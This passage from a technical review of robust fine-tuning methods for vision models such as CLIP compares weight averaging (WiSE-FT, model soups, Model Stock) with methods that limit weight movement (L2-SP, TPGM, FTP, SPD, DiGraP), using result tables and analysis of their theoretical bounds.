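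Stopping training early, training for fewer epochs or lowering the learning rate also keeps a model closer to its starting point. In tests with ViT-B/16, Wortsman and colleagues found that none of these matched WiSE-FT's best combinations of accuracy on reference and shifted data. The only alternative that did was another form of averaging, a running average of the weights during training. Moving the weights less therefore evidently doesn't fully explain WiSE-FT's success.

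Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the test data. The next table shows how this default performs on other models and gives the change in points from the fine-tuned or zero-shot model.

| Model at α = 0.5 | ImageNet | Change from fine-tuned | Shifted | Change from fine-tuned | Change from zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 81.7 | +0.4 | 63.0 | +9.2 | +4.9 |
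| CLIP ViT-L/14@336 | 86.8 | +0.6 | 76.9 | +8.3 | +3.5 |
| ALIGN | 86.3 | −1.9 | 78.4 | +3.4 | +3.8 |
| ViT-H/14 pre-trained on JFT | 82.9 | −2.5 | 72.1 | +2.3 | +6.8 |
| BASIC-M | 85.6 | −0.6 | 77.3 | +4.1 | +2.8 |
| BASIC-L | 87.9 | +0.4 | 83.4 | +7.1 | −0.7 |

The default lowers the ImageNet accuracy of ALIGN and the JFT model by about two points, and it leaves BASIC-L slightly less accurate on shifted data than it was before fine-tuning. Other values of α suit these models better. At α = 0.2, BASIC-L matches its fine-tuned version on ImageNet (87.5%) and beats its zero-shot version on shifted data (85.0%). The JFT model does best at a higher α, with 85.2% on ImageNet and 72.0% on shifted data at α = 0.8.

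Morelli and colleagues found that the method also works on SigLIP 2, a newer encoder. With α = 0.5, the best value they found, average accuracy on four shifted datasets rose from 60.5% to 72.8%, one percentage point above the zero-shot model. ImageNet accuracy rose from 82.8% to 84.8%.

### Why the average can beat both models

Averaging two networks trained from different random weights normally produces a network no better than chance, because corresponding weights have different functions in the two. WiSE-FT avoids this because θ₁ was fine-tuned from θ₀. Wortsman and colleagues tested models along the straight line from θ₀ to θ₁. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, each model was at least as accurate as choosing randomly between θ₀ and θ₁ for each image, with probabilities equal to their weights in the average. Earlier research had found similar low-error paths between two models fine-tuned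 from the same starting point.

A low-error path between the original and fine-tuned weights explains why the averaged network still works, but not why it should be better than both of the networks being averaged. Wortsman and colleagues leave open how error on reference data along the path relates to error on shifted data.

Averaging may also help because the zero-shot and fine-tuned models make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues studied this in models where only the head was fine-tuned, for which averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs. They counted the images that exactly one of two heads classified correctly. They found more such images for the zero-shot and fine-tuned heads than for two heads trained on different halves of ImageNet, on both reference and shifted data.

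Different mistakes help only if the average tends to match the model that is right. Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between a model's highest and second-highest class scores. The fine-tuned head was more confident on ImageNet, and the zero-shot head was more confident on shifted data. For example, if the zero-shot head gives a sketch scores of 3 for "lemon" and 1 for "orange", and the fine-tuned head gives it 1.5 and 2, the averages are 2.25 and 1.5, so the prediction is "lemon", the answer of the more confident zero-shot head. When the two heads disagreed, the average matched the zero-shot answer more often than the fine-tuned one on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet. With α = 0.5, this version of WiSE-FT reached 83.7% on ImageNet and 75.9% on shifted data, where the fine-tuned head alone reached 72.6%.

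The same benefit appears when the models share no weights. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of an independently trained convolutional network, EfficientNet-B6. On shifted data, the EfficientNet scored 62.3% and CLIP 73.4%, while an equal mixture scored 75.9% and lost only 0.3 points on ImageNet relative to the EfficientNet. The weights of these two models cannot be interpolated, so complementary mistakes are enough to produce a gain.

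Whether this reasoning carries over to end-to-end fine-tuning depends on how closely averaging weights resembles averaging outputs. If the outputs change linearly with the parameters between θ₀ and θ₁, then

$$f(\theta_\alpha) = f(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_0)^\top(\theta_1 - \theta_0) = (1-\alpha)\,f(\theta_0) + \alpha\,f(\theta_1)$$

and the two are identical. Measurements on real models suggest that this is only a rough approximation. Morelli and colleagues compared encoders by centred kernel alignment, a score that equals 1 when two encoders arrange the same images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. The fine-tuned encoder scored 0.40 against the zero-shot one. Averaging the two encoders' feature vectors gave 0.67, while WiSE-FT gave 0.83. Averaging weights therefore restores more of the original arrangement than averaging features does, and complementary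 mistakes are probably only part of the explanation.

### Averaging several fine-tuned models

Model soups, which Mitchell Wortsman and others introduced in 2022, average the weights of many models fine-tuned from the same starting point with different training settings. A uniform soup includes all of them. A greedy soup adds them one at a time, best first, and keeps each one only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall. The drawback is having to train dozens of models.

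In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) proposed a way to get a result similar to a model soup, which averages the weights of many fine-tuned models, from only two fine-tuned models. They also reproduced model soups with 48 fine-tuned versions of CLIP ViT-B/32.

| Method | Models trained | ImageNet | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0 | 63.3 | 48.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 78.4 | 47.0 |
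| Uniform soup | 48 | 79.8 | 52.1 |
| Greedy soup | 48 | 80.4 | 50.8 |
| Model Stock | 2 | 79.9 | 51.0 |

Model Stock did less well on shifted data in a second comparison, with longer training and stronger image augmentation. It reached 81.2% on ImageNet and 48.7% on shifted data, while soups of 71 models that started from a linear probe reached at least 50.7% on shifted data.

Model Stock relies on a geometric regularity. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned 50 copies of the same model that differed only in their random seed. Within each layer, all the copies ended up at nearly the same distance ℓ from the original weights, and the changes in any two copies formed nearly the same angle φ. From these two facts, the squared distance between the original weights and the average of N copies is

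$$\lVert \bar\theta_N - \theta_0 \rVert^2 = \frac{\ell^2}{N}\big(1 + (N-1)\cos\varphi\big)$$

which falls towards ℓ² cos φ as N grows. If φ is 60°, the average of very many copies lies at 71% of the distance of a single copy. Averaging fine-tuned models therefore also moves the result back towards the zero-shot model, even though the zero-shot model is not part of the average.

Jang and colleagues call the average of infinitely many copies the centre and argue that models closer to it perform better. With only a few copies, the point closest to the centre is a mixture of their average and the original weights:

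$$\theta_{\mathrm{stock}} = t\,\bar\theta_N + (1-t)\,\theta_0, \qquad t = \frac{N\cos\varphi}{1 + (N-1)\cos\varphi}$$

For two copies at an angle of 60°, t is two-thirds, so the original weights make up a third of the mixture. Model Stock computes t separately for each layer and, in its standard form, repeats the merge after every epoch. Setting N = 1 gives t = cos φ, which corresponds to the point on WiSE-FT's line closest to the centre. Jang and colleagues take this as the reason WiSE-FT improves on the fine-tuned model.

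Their own measurements support the claim for ImageNet but not for shifted data. Each Model Stock result in the table comes from a single merge after training.

| Model | Distance from centre | ImageNet | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned copy | 13.13 | 79.7 | 46.4 |
| Average of 2 | 9.19 | 80.2 | 47.8 |
| Average of 5 | 5.63 | 80.5 | 48.5 |
| Average of 50 (the centre) | about 0 | 80.6 | 48.9 |
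| Model Stock, 2 copies | 7.62 | 80.3 | 50.4 |
| Model Stock, 3 copies | 6.49 | 80.4 | 50.2 |
| Model Stock, 4 copies | 5.16 | 80.5 | 49.8 |

Plain averages of fine-tuned weights become more accurate on both in-distribution and shifted data as they approach the centre of those weights. Model Stock's accuracy on shifted data falls as it gets closer to the centre, and all three versions are more accurate on those data than the centre. Unlike the centre, they explicitly include a share of the original weights. Jang and colleagues also mapped the error around these models and found that the best point for each shifted set lay on the line between the centre and the zero-shot model. It was close to the centre for ImageNet-V2 and much closer to the zero-shot model for ImageNet-A. Averaging several fine-tuned copies removes variation due to the random seed, which improves accuracy on both kinds of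 data. Accuracy on shifted data also improves when the weights move back towards the original ones, and how far they should move depends on the shift.

### A separate mixture for each image

Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, argue that a single α cannot be ideal for all data because the best mixture depends on the data. They tested mixtures of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16. When they averaged the models' output probabilities, accuracy peaked at α = 0.5 on ImageNet and α = 0.3 on shifted data. Using 0.3 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.6 points from its peak, and using 0.5 lowered accuracy on shifted data by 1.6 points. The peaks also differed when they averaged the weights, at 0.7 to 0.8 for ImageNet and 0.4 for shifted data.

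Their alternative, variance reduction fine-tuning (VRF), runs both models and sets the mixture for each image separately:

1. Before testing, it collects the training images that the fine-tuned model classifies correctly and the zero-shot model gets wrong, and stores their fine-tuned feature vectors.
2. For a test image x, it computes the distance d(x) from the image's feature vector to its k-th nearest neighbour in this collection, with k equal to 0.1% of the collection's size.
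3. It mixes the two models' probabilities, giving the fine-tuned model the weight

$$\omega(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d(x)-a)/b}}$$

The constants a and b come from validation on reference data. For ViT-B/32, a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, which gives the fine-tuned model a weight of 0.70 at a distance of 1.0 and 0.46 at a distance of 1.6. The fine-tuned model therefore gets more weight on images close to known failures of the zero-shot model. The test images closest to these failures were mostly of fine-grained species, such as particular newts and butterflies, and the most distant ones included tattoos, cartoons and sketches.

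The theoretical argument treats each model's error as random noise. If the two errors are independent, with variances V₀(x) for the zero-shot model and V₁(x) for the fine-tuned one, the mixture with the least variance gives the fine-tuned model the weight V₀/(V₀ + V₁). Independence is doubtful because the fine-tuned model started as a copy of the zero-shot one. Zhu and colleagues therefore also derived the best weight for correlated errors, which declined with distance as well.

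The table compares the methods on ViT-B/16. Zhu and colleagues chose α for the second and third rows using accuracy on reference data. The last two rows come from their full list of results for weight averaging.

| Method | ImageNet | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 53.7 |
| Averaged outputs | 82.2 | 60.2 |
| Averaged weights | 82.5 | 60.6 |
| VRF | 82.3 | 61.8 |
| Averaged weights, α = 0.6 | 82.4 | 61.9 |
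| Averaged weights, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 |

VRF improves on output averaging because it matches that method's best ImageNet accuracy and best shifted accuracy at the same time. Its lead over WiSE-FT depends on how α was chosen. At α = 0.6, WiSE-FT matches VRF on both measures with one network, while VRF runs two and needs twice the compute. Choosing α by ImageNet accuracy tends to give values that are too high for shifted data, because between 0.6 and 0.8 ImageNet accuracy barely changes while shifted accuracy drops by three points.

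Combining the two models worked better than choosing one for each image. Zhu and colleagues tried five detectors that send familiar-looking images to the fine-tuned model and the rest to the zero-shot model. None scored above 81.5% on ImageNet or 58.4% on shifted data. Each model correctly classifies some images of the kind that the other usually handles better.

Many papers choose α using the test sets. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which describes a model for searching a clothing catalogue, does this openly and argues that tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. That is reasonable given the size of the effect, since on ViT-L/14@336 the best α scores only 0.5 points higher on shifted data than the default of α = 0.5. But users facing unfamiliar images have no such test set, so results at the default are a fairer guide to how well the method will work for them.

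### Conflicting results on camera-trap images

The zero-shot model is weak on iWildCam and FMoW, so averaging its weights equally with the fine-tuned weights might reduce performance. Two papers disagree on whether it does. Each cell gives the score after ordinary fine-tuning, then the WiSE-FT score at α = 0.5. iWildCam scores are macro F1, and the shifted FMoW score is accuracy in the worst region.

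| Dataset | Paper and CLIP model | Reference | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Wortsman and colleagues, ViT-L/14@336 | 52.1 → 55.8 | 39.9 → 46.1 |
| iWildCam | Morelli and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 47.2 → 38.6 | 35.6 → 30.8 |
| FMoW | Wortsman and colleagues, ViT-L/14@336 | 73.3 → 73.0 | 46.0 → 49.5 |
| FMoW | Morelli and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 68.6 → 61.5 | 40.2 → 40.3 |

The model is the most visible difference. ViT-L/14@336 is larger, takes larger images and has a better zero-shot score on iWildCam's shifted data. Wortsman and colleagues also used a higher standard learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵ compared with Morelli and colleagues' 10⁻⁵, and the largest batches that fitted on eight GPUs, while Morelli and colleagues used batches of 32 images. Both trained for ten epochs.

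Another weakness of Morelli and colleagues' comparison is that they took the scores for ordinary fine-tuning from an earlier paper, and those scores do not seem to belong to the model they averaged. The best α they report for iWildCam is 0.8, which scores 44.8 on reference data and 33.1 on shifted data. If their own fine-tuned model had matched the earlier paper's scores of 47.2 and 35.6, α = 1 would have been better on both. The drop on shifted data from 35.6 to 30.8 at α = 0.5 therefore probably combines the effect of averaging with a difference between two fine-tuned models. Their own curve shows the effect of averaging alone more clearly, with α = 0.5 scoring 2.3 points below α = 0.8.

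Aminbeidokhti and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they compared each fine-tuned model with and without averaging. At α = 0.5, averaging improved every method they tried on DomainNet, where the zero-shot model is strong, but made the same methods worse on iWildCam, where it is weak. This result is consistent with what Morelli and colleagues reported about the default value, and it suggests that a weak zero-shot model calls for a higher α. However, Wortsman and colleagues gained 6.2 points from averaging even though their zero-shot model was also far worse than its fine-tuned version, so the zero-shot model's weakness can't be the only factor. Differences in model size or training settings could also explain the conflicting results.

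### One coefficient for all the weights

WiSE-FT shrinks the change in every parameter by the same factor, whether or not the change was useful. *RoFt-Mol* (2025), a study of fine-tuning for models of molecules, proves a result that makes this limitation precise. It compares WiSE-FT with training under a penalty on squared weight distance. If the loss is quadratic, with curvature λ in a given direction, and the penalty has strength δ, then the penalised solution is also a mixture of the original and fine-tuned weights. In that direction, the share of the fine-tuned weights is

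$$\alpha_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \delta}$$

With δ = 1, the penalty keeps 90% of the change along a direction of curvature 9 but only 9% along a direction of curvature 0.1. It preserves the changes that matter most to the reference loss and mostly undoes the others, instead of scaling every change by the same factor. Wortsman and colleagues found that such a penalty did not match WiSE-FT on ImageNet. The quadratic assumption may fail over the distances that fine-tuning covers, and changes that barely affect the reference loss may still be useful on shifted data.

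Other recent methods choose different factors for different parts of the network after training. LiNeS scales the change in each layer according to the layer's depth. MonoSoup, from *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026), reweights the spectral components of a single fine-tuned model's weights. On CLIP ViT-B/32, it was more accurate than the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and all five shifted sets. Averaging the reweighted model with the zero-shot one gave better combinations of reference and shifted accuracy than WiSE-FT or LiNeS. A uniform α is therefore a strong default for CLIP on ImageNet, but even there it is not the most accurate option.

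## Limiting weight movement during training

WiSE-FT fine-tunes the model without restricting the weights, then moves them part of the way back to their original values. Other methods limit how far the weights can move during training. On ImageNet, these methods have mostly worked worse than WiSE-FT, even though they can search for a good solution anywhere within the limit, while averaging can only reach points on the straight line between the fine-tuned and original weights.

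In the formulas below, θ₀ stands for the original weights, g<sub>t</sub> for the gradient of the training loss at step t, and θ̃<sub>t</sub> for the weights after an ordinary optimiser step, before any restriction is applied.

### A penalty on weight distance

The simplest restriction is L2-SP, which Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) proposed in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. "SP" stands for "starting point". The method adds the squared weight distance to the training loss:

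$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

With learning rate η, a gradient step becomes

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t - 2\eta\lambda\,(\theta_{t-1} - \theta_0)$$

The last term undoes a fraction 2ηλ of the accumulated movement at every step. Weight decay, the standard penalty in deep learning, uses zero instead of θ₀, so it can pull a network away from its pre-trained weights. When the task needs a new head, Li and colleagues apply L2-SP to the encoder and ordinary weight decay to the head.

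The L2-SP penalty improved on weight decay when fine-tuning convolutional networks pre-trained on ImageNet or on Places365, a collection of scenes. Accuracy rose from 81.4% with weight decay to 85.1% with L2-SP on 120 dog breeds, and from 79.6% to 84.2% on 67 kinds of indoor scene. L2-SP also preserved more accuracy on the original task. After training on dogs, ImageNet accuracy with the original classifier fell by 4.7 points with L2-SP and by 14.1 with weight decay. The gains on dogs and scenes are on reference data after training on small datasets, where overfitting is a serious problem, and do not measure robustness to a shift.

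### A permitted radius for each layer

Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020) argue in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* that penalising weight movement gives poor control over how far the weights move. In a linear model with a convex loss, each penalty strength corresponds to some maximum distance if training runs to completion. Practitioners usually stop training a deep network once its accuracy levels off, but Gouk and colleagues found that the training loss was often still falling then, so the penalty had not enforced any particular limit.

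Their alternative is a hard limit. After every optimiser step, they project each layer l back to within a radius γ<sub>l</sub> of its original weights:

$$\theta^{(l)} = \theta_0^{(l)} + \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\gamma_l}{\lVert \tilde\theta^{(l)} - \theta_0^{(l)} \rVert}\right)\big(\tilde\theta^{(l)} - \theta_0^{(l)}\big)$$

If a layer has moved 3 units and the radius is 2, the layer keeps two-thirds of its change. This gives that layer the same weights as averaging with α = 2/3.

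Gouk and colleagues limited weight movement using either Euclidean distance or the maximum absolute row sum (MARS), which is the largest total of absolute changes in any row of a weight matrix. On photographs of aircraft types, again using reference data, a ResNet-101 reached 51.8% accuracy without restriction, 60.2% with L2-SP, 69.6% with a Euclidean radius and 72.0% with a MARS radius.

To keep tuning manageable, they used one radius for all pre-trained layers. Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023) learn a separate one for each layer in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*. Their method, TPGM, works as follows:

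1. Take an ordinary optimiser step on a batch of training images.
2. Hold the resulting weights fixed and adjust the radii by gradient descent on the projected model's loss on validation images.
3. Project the weights using the new radii.

The validation images come from the reference data, so the method never uses shifted images. The learned radii were smaller for layers near the input than for layers near the output, which matches the common view that early layers compute more general features.

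TPGM's extra loop makes training slow. *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (Tian, Smith and colleagues, 2023) avoids it by using the next training batch in place of validation images. The method, FTP, applies a MARS radius to the rows i of each weight matrix and calculates the gradient for the radius from quantities already available:

$$\nabla\gamma_t = \sum_i \frac{g_t^{(i)\top}\big(\tilde\theta_{t-1}^{(i)} - \theta_0^{(i)}\big)}{\lVert \tilde\theta_{t-1}^{(i)} - \theta_0^{(i)} \rVert_1}$$

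A positive gradient means that moving further from θ₀ would raise the loss on the new batch, so the Adam optimiser shrinks the radius. A negative gradient makes it grow. If the radii become too tight to fit the training data, the user can scale down the positive gradients. Setting them to zero prevents the radii from ever shrinking. In one test, a training step took 0.51 seconds with FTP, 0.80 with TPGM and 0.35 with ordinary fine-tuning.

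### Pulling back selected layers

L2-SP pulls on every layer at every step. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024) propose pulling on only some of them in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*. Their method, Selective Projection Decay (SPD), tests each layer at each step and pulls it back only if

$$c_t = -g_t^\top(\theta_{t-1} - \theta_0) < 0$$

The vector −g<sub>t</sub> is the direction of steepest descent, and θ<sub>t−1</sub> − θ₀ is the movement so far. A negative c<sub>t</sub> means that the two point in broadly opposite directions, so the current batch favours moving the layer back. For such a layer, the update is

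$$\theta_t = \tilde\theta_t - \lambda r_t(\tilde\theta_t - \theta_0), \qquad r_t = \frac{\max(0,\ d_t - d_{t-1})}{d_t}$$

where d<sub>t</sub> = ‖θ̃<sub>t</sub> − θ₀‖ is the layer's distance after the ordinary step and d<sub>t−1</sub> = ‖θ<sub>t−1</sub> − θ₀‖ is its distance before it. Suppose the distance grows from 1.0 to 1.1. With λ = 1, SPD returns it to 1.0, and with λ = 2 it reduces it to 0.9. If the distance has not grown, r<sub>t</sub> is zero and nothing happens. A very small step of plain gradient descent would already bring such a layer closer to θ₀, so SPD mostly counteracts Adam's momentum, which can carry a layer outward after the gradient has turned.

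Directional gradient projection, or DiGraP, changes the gradient before the optimiser uses it. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, treat low training loss and low weight distance as two goals. The goals conflict in a layer when g<sub>t</sub><sup>⊤</sup>(θ<sub>t−1</sub> − θ₀) < 0, because a descent step then increases the distance. With u = θ<sub>t−1</sub> − θ₀, the new gradient in that case is

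$$g_t' = g_t - \omega\,\frac{g_t^\top u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\,u, \qquad 0 \le \omega \le 1$$

Setting ω = 1 removes the gradient's whole outward component, and ω = 0 leaves the gradient unchanged. Each layer learns its own ω, starting from zero so that the model can first adapt to the task. The method amounts to L2-SP with a penalty strength that varies by layer and step.

DiGraP acts when the gradient pushes a layer away from θ₀, whereas SPD acts when the gradient favours moving the layer back. However, the pseudocode in the DiGraP paper contradicts the text by applying the projection when the gradient would move the layer back towards θ₀, which would remove that movement. It is therefore unclear which rule produced the published results.

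### Results on ImageNet and DomainNet

The next table compares these methods on CLIP ViT-B models fine-tuned on ImageNet from the text head. The TPGM paper reports one set of runs, and the FTP and SPD papers share another. "Shifted" is the average over ImageNet-V2, R, Sketch and A, recalculated from the individual scores because the papers group the datasets differently and some printed averages do not match the scores in their columns. Scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are lower than in other papers because the model had to choose among all 1,000 classes, not the 200 in each test set.

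| Method | ImageNet (TPGM paper) | Shifted (TPGM paper) | ImageNet (FTP, SPD papers) | Shifted (FTP, SPD papers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67.7 | 48.6 | 67.7 | 48.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.2 | 49.2 | 83.7 | 46.0 |
| LP-FT | 83.5 | 48.7 | 83.0 | 46.6 |
| L2-SP | 84.1 | 49.1 | 83.4 | 46.1 |
| TPGM | 84.2 | 55.3 | – | – |
| FTP | – | – | 84.2 | 49.7 |
| SPD | – | – | 84.2 | 50.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.1 | 56.4 | 80.9 | 55.8 |

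L2-SP made almost no difference in either set of runs. FTP and SPD improved on ordinary fine-tuning by about four points on shifted data but beat the zero-shot model by only one or two. WiSE-FT beat the zero-shot model by more than seven points but lost two to three on ImageNet.

TPGM comes close to WiSE-FT on shifted data without that cost, but it did not restrict training in this experiment. Tian, Dai and colleagues let ordinary fine-tuning finish, then learned the radii and projected the weights once, which is weight averaging with a different α for each layer. When they adjusted TPGM to give up some ImageNet accuracy, it reached 82.4% on ImageNet and 57.0% on shifted data, slightly better than WiSE-FT on both, so learning α for each layer helped a little.

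FTP projects at every step and scored 5.6 points lower than TPGM on shifted data. The two papers' baselines differ by about three points, so the training recipe probably accounts for part of that gap. But averaging also raised the scores of models trained with limits on weight movement. Tian, Huang and Kira averaged their SPD model with the zero-shot model and reached 81.7% on ImageNet and 56.5% on shifted data, the latter 6.4 points above SPD alone. They chose the average with the best test scores, which inflates the result somewhat, but not by enough to explain the whole gain.

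The DomainNet runs cover 345 classes, again with photographs as reference data and four other styles as shifted data. They use two ResNet-50 encoders, one from CLIP and one pre-trained with MoCo-v3 on unlabeled ImageNet images.

| Method | MoCo-v3, reference | MoCo-v3, shifted | CLIP, reference | CLIP, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.0 | 34.5 | 80.9 | 34.2 |
| Only batch-normalisation layers trained | 78.3 | 30.3 | 78.3 | 36.7 |
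| LP-FT | 82.9 | 36.8 | 80.8 | 36.8 |
| L2-SP | 81.5 | 36.2 | 82.1 | 38.3 |
| TPGM | 82.7 | 36.9 | 83.6 | 39.7 |
| FTP | 82.2 | 37.6 | 84.2 | 39.9 |
| DiGraP | 82.2 | 38.0 | – | – |

In these experiments, TPGM projected the weights at every step, and limiting how far they moved helped. With CLIP, L2-SP added 4.1 points on shifted data and FTP added 5.7. With MoCo-v3, LP-FT did about as well as TPGM, even though LP-FT sets no explicit limit on distance. The CLIP runs did not start from the text head, and the papers report no zero-shot score, so the CLIP gains are relative to ordinary fine-tuning and may not be improvements over the original model.

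Tian, Dai and colleagues suggest that L2-SP failed on ImageNet because it does not combine well with the elaborate training recipes that Transformers need. Those recipes already include other forms of regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images, so adding a penalty may help less. Independent comparisons would help settle this, since TPGM, FTP, SPD and DiGraP all come from overlapping teams at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the later papers reuse many of the earlier baseline scores.

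### Limits on rank, layers and training time

LoRA keeps the original matrix W₀ of a layer fixed and learns a change that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + W_{\mathrm{up}} W_{\mathrm{down}}$$

If W₀ is 768 × 768 and the rank r is 8, W<sub>up</sub> has 768 × 8 entries and W<sub>down</sub> has 8 × 768, so training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. The change can only affect the layer's output along eight directions, but the low rank doesn't limit its size. For example, if p and q are unit vectors, the matrix s·pq<sup>⊤</sup> has rank one and Euclidean norm s for any s > 0.

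A model can still move far from its pre-trained weights when part of the network is frozen. Changing a single weight by 10 gives a weight distance of 10, while changing a million weights by 0.001 each gives a distance of 1. Weight decay on LoRA's two matrices limits movement by pulling their product toward zero, which corresponds to the original model. It therefore acts as a distance penalty, and the SPD and DiGraP papers treat it as equivalent to L2-SP.

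The effect of freezing depends on whether the trainable part can adapt the model to the task. In the DomainNet table, training only the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the features, raised accuracy under distribution shift by 2.5 points with CLIP and lowered it by 4.2 with MoCo-v3. On ImageNet, Tian, Dai and colleagues also tested BitFit, which trains only the constant terms added in each layer. It scored within 0.1 points of a linear probe on every test set, so training those terms added almost nothing. When Li and colleagues froze different numbers of early layers in a ResNet-101, freezing improved fine-tuning with weight decay considerably, but never enough to beat L2-SP with all layers trainable.

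Adding further restrictions to LoRA can also reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues used LoRA to train PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, to name the objects in DomainNet photographs. LoRA raised average accuracy on five shifted sets from 33.8% to 59.6%. Adding FTP lowered it to 58.6% and reduced reference accuracy from 92.6% to 87.5%. Using WiSE-FT instead lowered shifted accuracy to 52.9%, while DiGraP raised it to 61.2%. Low-rank training had improved accuracy on both kinds of data, so pulling the weights back towards a much weaker starting model had little benefit.

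A small learning rate and early stopping restrict distance without an explicit penalty. After T steps of gradient descent, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert \theta_T - \theta_0 \rVert \le \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert g_t \rVert$$

so small steps, or few of them, keep the weights close as long as the gradients do not grow to compensate. For a quadratic loss with curvature h in some direction, t steps complete a share of about 1 − e<sup>−ηht</sup> of the movement to the optimum. With ηt = 1, that share is over 99.9% for a curvature of 9 and 9.5% for a curvature of 0.1. The penalty in the earlier calculation for averaged weights kept 90% and 9% in the same two cases. Early stopping and an L2 penalty therefore both favour directions that matter to the reference loss. Gouk and colleagues suspect that early stopping is also why very loose radii harmed their models only slightly: training ended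 before the weights could use all the room they had.

### What the theorems prove

Gouk and colleagues derive an upper bound on test loss. Let layer j have weights of norm at most B<sub>j</sub>, and let it end up at most D<sub>j</sub> from its pre-trained weights, both in the MARS norm. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] \le \hat\ell + \frac{4\sqrt{\log(2d)}\;c\,\rho\, C \left(\sum_j \frac{D_j}{B_j}\right)\prod_j 2B_j}{\sqrt m} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

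Here ℓ̂ is the average training loss, d is the number of input values, C is their largest size, c is the number of classes, and ρ is a limit on how fast the loss can change with the scores. The middle term shrinks as D<sub>j</sub> shrinks, so a smaller permitted distance gives a stronger guarantee that test loss will be close to training loss. *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* (2021) proves a different bound with the same trade-off. A larger permitted distance lets the network fit the training data more closely but weakens the guarantee.

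The expected loss on the left is for new images from the reference distribution, because the proof assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected losses on two distributions differ by at most their total variation distance, which is 1 if the distributions do not overlap. Photographs and sketches hardly overlap, so adding this distance to the bound gives no useful limit on the loss for sketches, however small D<sub>j</sub> is. The bound is also very loose, partly because of the factor of 2 for every layer. Gouk and colleagues say that it cannot yet guarantee a useful level of accuracy or help choose between models.

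Tian, Smith and colleagues offer an argument about sensitivity to the input. Let Δh(x) be the difference between the fine-tuned and original features of an image x, and suppose that

$$\lVert \Delta h(x) - \Delta h(x') \rVert \le L_d\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for all pairs of inputs. If the original features change by at most L₀ times the change in the input, the fine-tuned features change by at most L₀ + L<sub>d</sub> times that amount. For a single linear layer, keeping its weights within a MARS radius of L<sub>d</sub> guarantees the inequality, when the largest entry of a vector measures its size. This gives projection a mathematical motivation, but the result about radii does not cover a whole nonlinear network.

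Low sensitivity also doesn't guarantee accuracy on shifted data. A sketch of a lemon and a photograph of one have very different pixel values, so their features can differ greatly even when the rate of change is limited. Adding the same large vector to the features of every image leaves Δh constant, so L<sub>d</sub> is zero, but it could change every prediction.

Tian, Dai and colleagues analyse inputs outside the training data more directly, using a linear model with fewer training examples than input dimensions. They split each input into a part that lies within the span of the training inputs, with average size τ, and a part orthogonal to them, with average size τ<sub>⊥</sub>. If the pre-trained weights are a distance ε from the true ones, and projection keeps a share α of the movement, the expected error is at most

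$$(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon\,\tau + \big(\varepsilon + \alpha\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert\big)\,\tau_\perp$$

Moving further reduces the first term and increases the second, so the bound seems to favor a small α when the pre-trained model is good, but it allows for any weights that fit the training data. Plain gradient descent changes a linear model only along its training inputs, so predictions for the part of an input orthogonal to them do not change. The error that grows with α then disappears, and projection mostly reduces accuracy within the span of the training inputs. Real networks can change their predictions on unfamiliar images, but the bound does not show that moving less would prevent this.

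### Weight distance as a predictor of shifted accuracy

Tian, Huang and Kira fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B separately on each of DomainNet's six styles and measured how far the weights moved from their original values. Each cell gives that distance, then the average accuracy on the other five styles. The paper reports an average of 36.9 for SPD fine-tuned on paintings, but SPD's five scores average 39.6.

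| Fine-tuned on | Ordinary fine-tuning | L2-SP | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.53 / 39.3 | 0.70 / 37.3 | 0.51 / 45.9 |
| Clip art | 0.83 / 36.4 | 0.70 / 36.5 | 0.40 / 41.4 |
| Paintings | 0.81 / 35.5 | 0.67 / 33.6 | 0.38 / 39.6 |
| Sketches | 0.95 / 34.3 | 0.67 / 35.8 | 0.40 / 39.4 |
| Quick line drawings | 1.72 / 5.1 | 0.77 / 5.6 | 0.58 / 16.7 |
| Infographics | 0.85 / 34.5 | 0.70 / 34.9 | 0.36 / 40.8 |

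The evidence that staying close to θ₀ preserves robustness seems mixed. The SPD models were the closest to θ₀ and the most accurate in every row, but on photographs, L2-SP cut the distance by more than half and lost two points on shifted data.

A second experiment varied the strength of each method while training on clip art. Shifted accuracy here is the average accuracy on photographs, sketches, line drawings and paintings.

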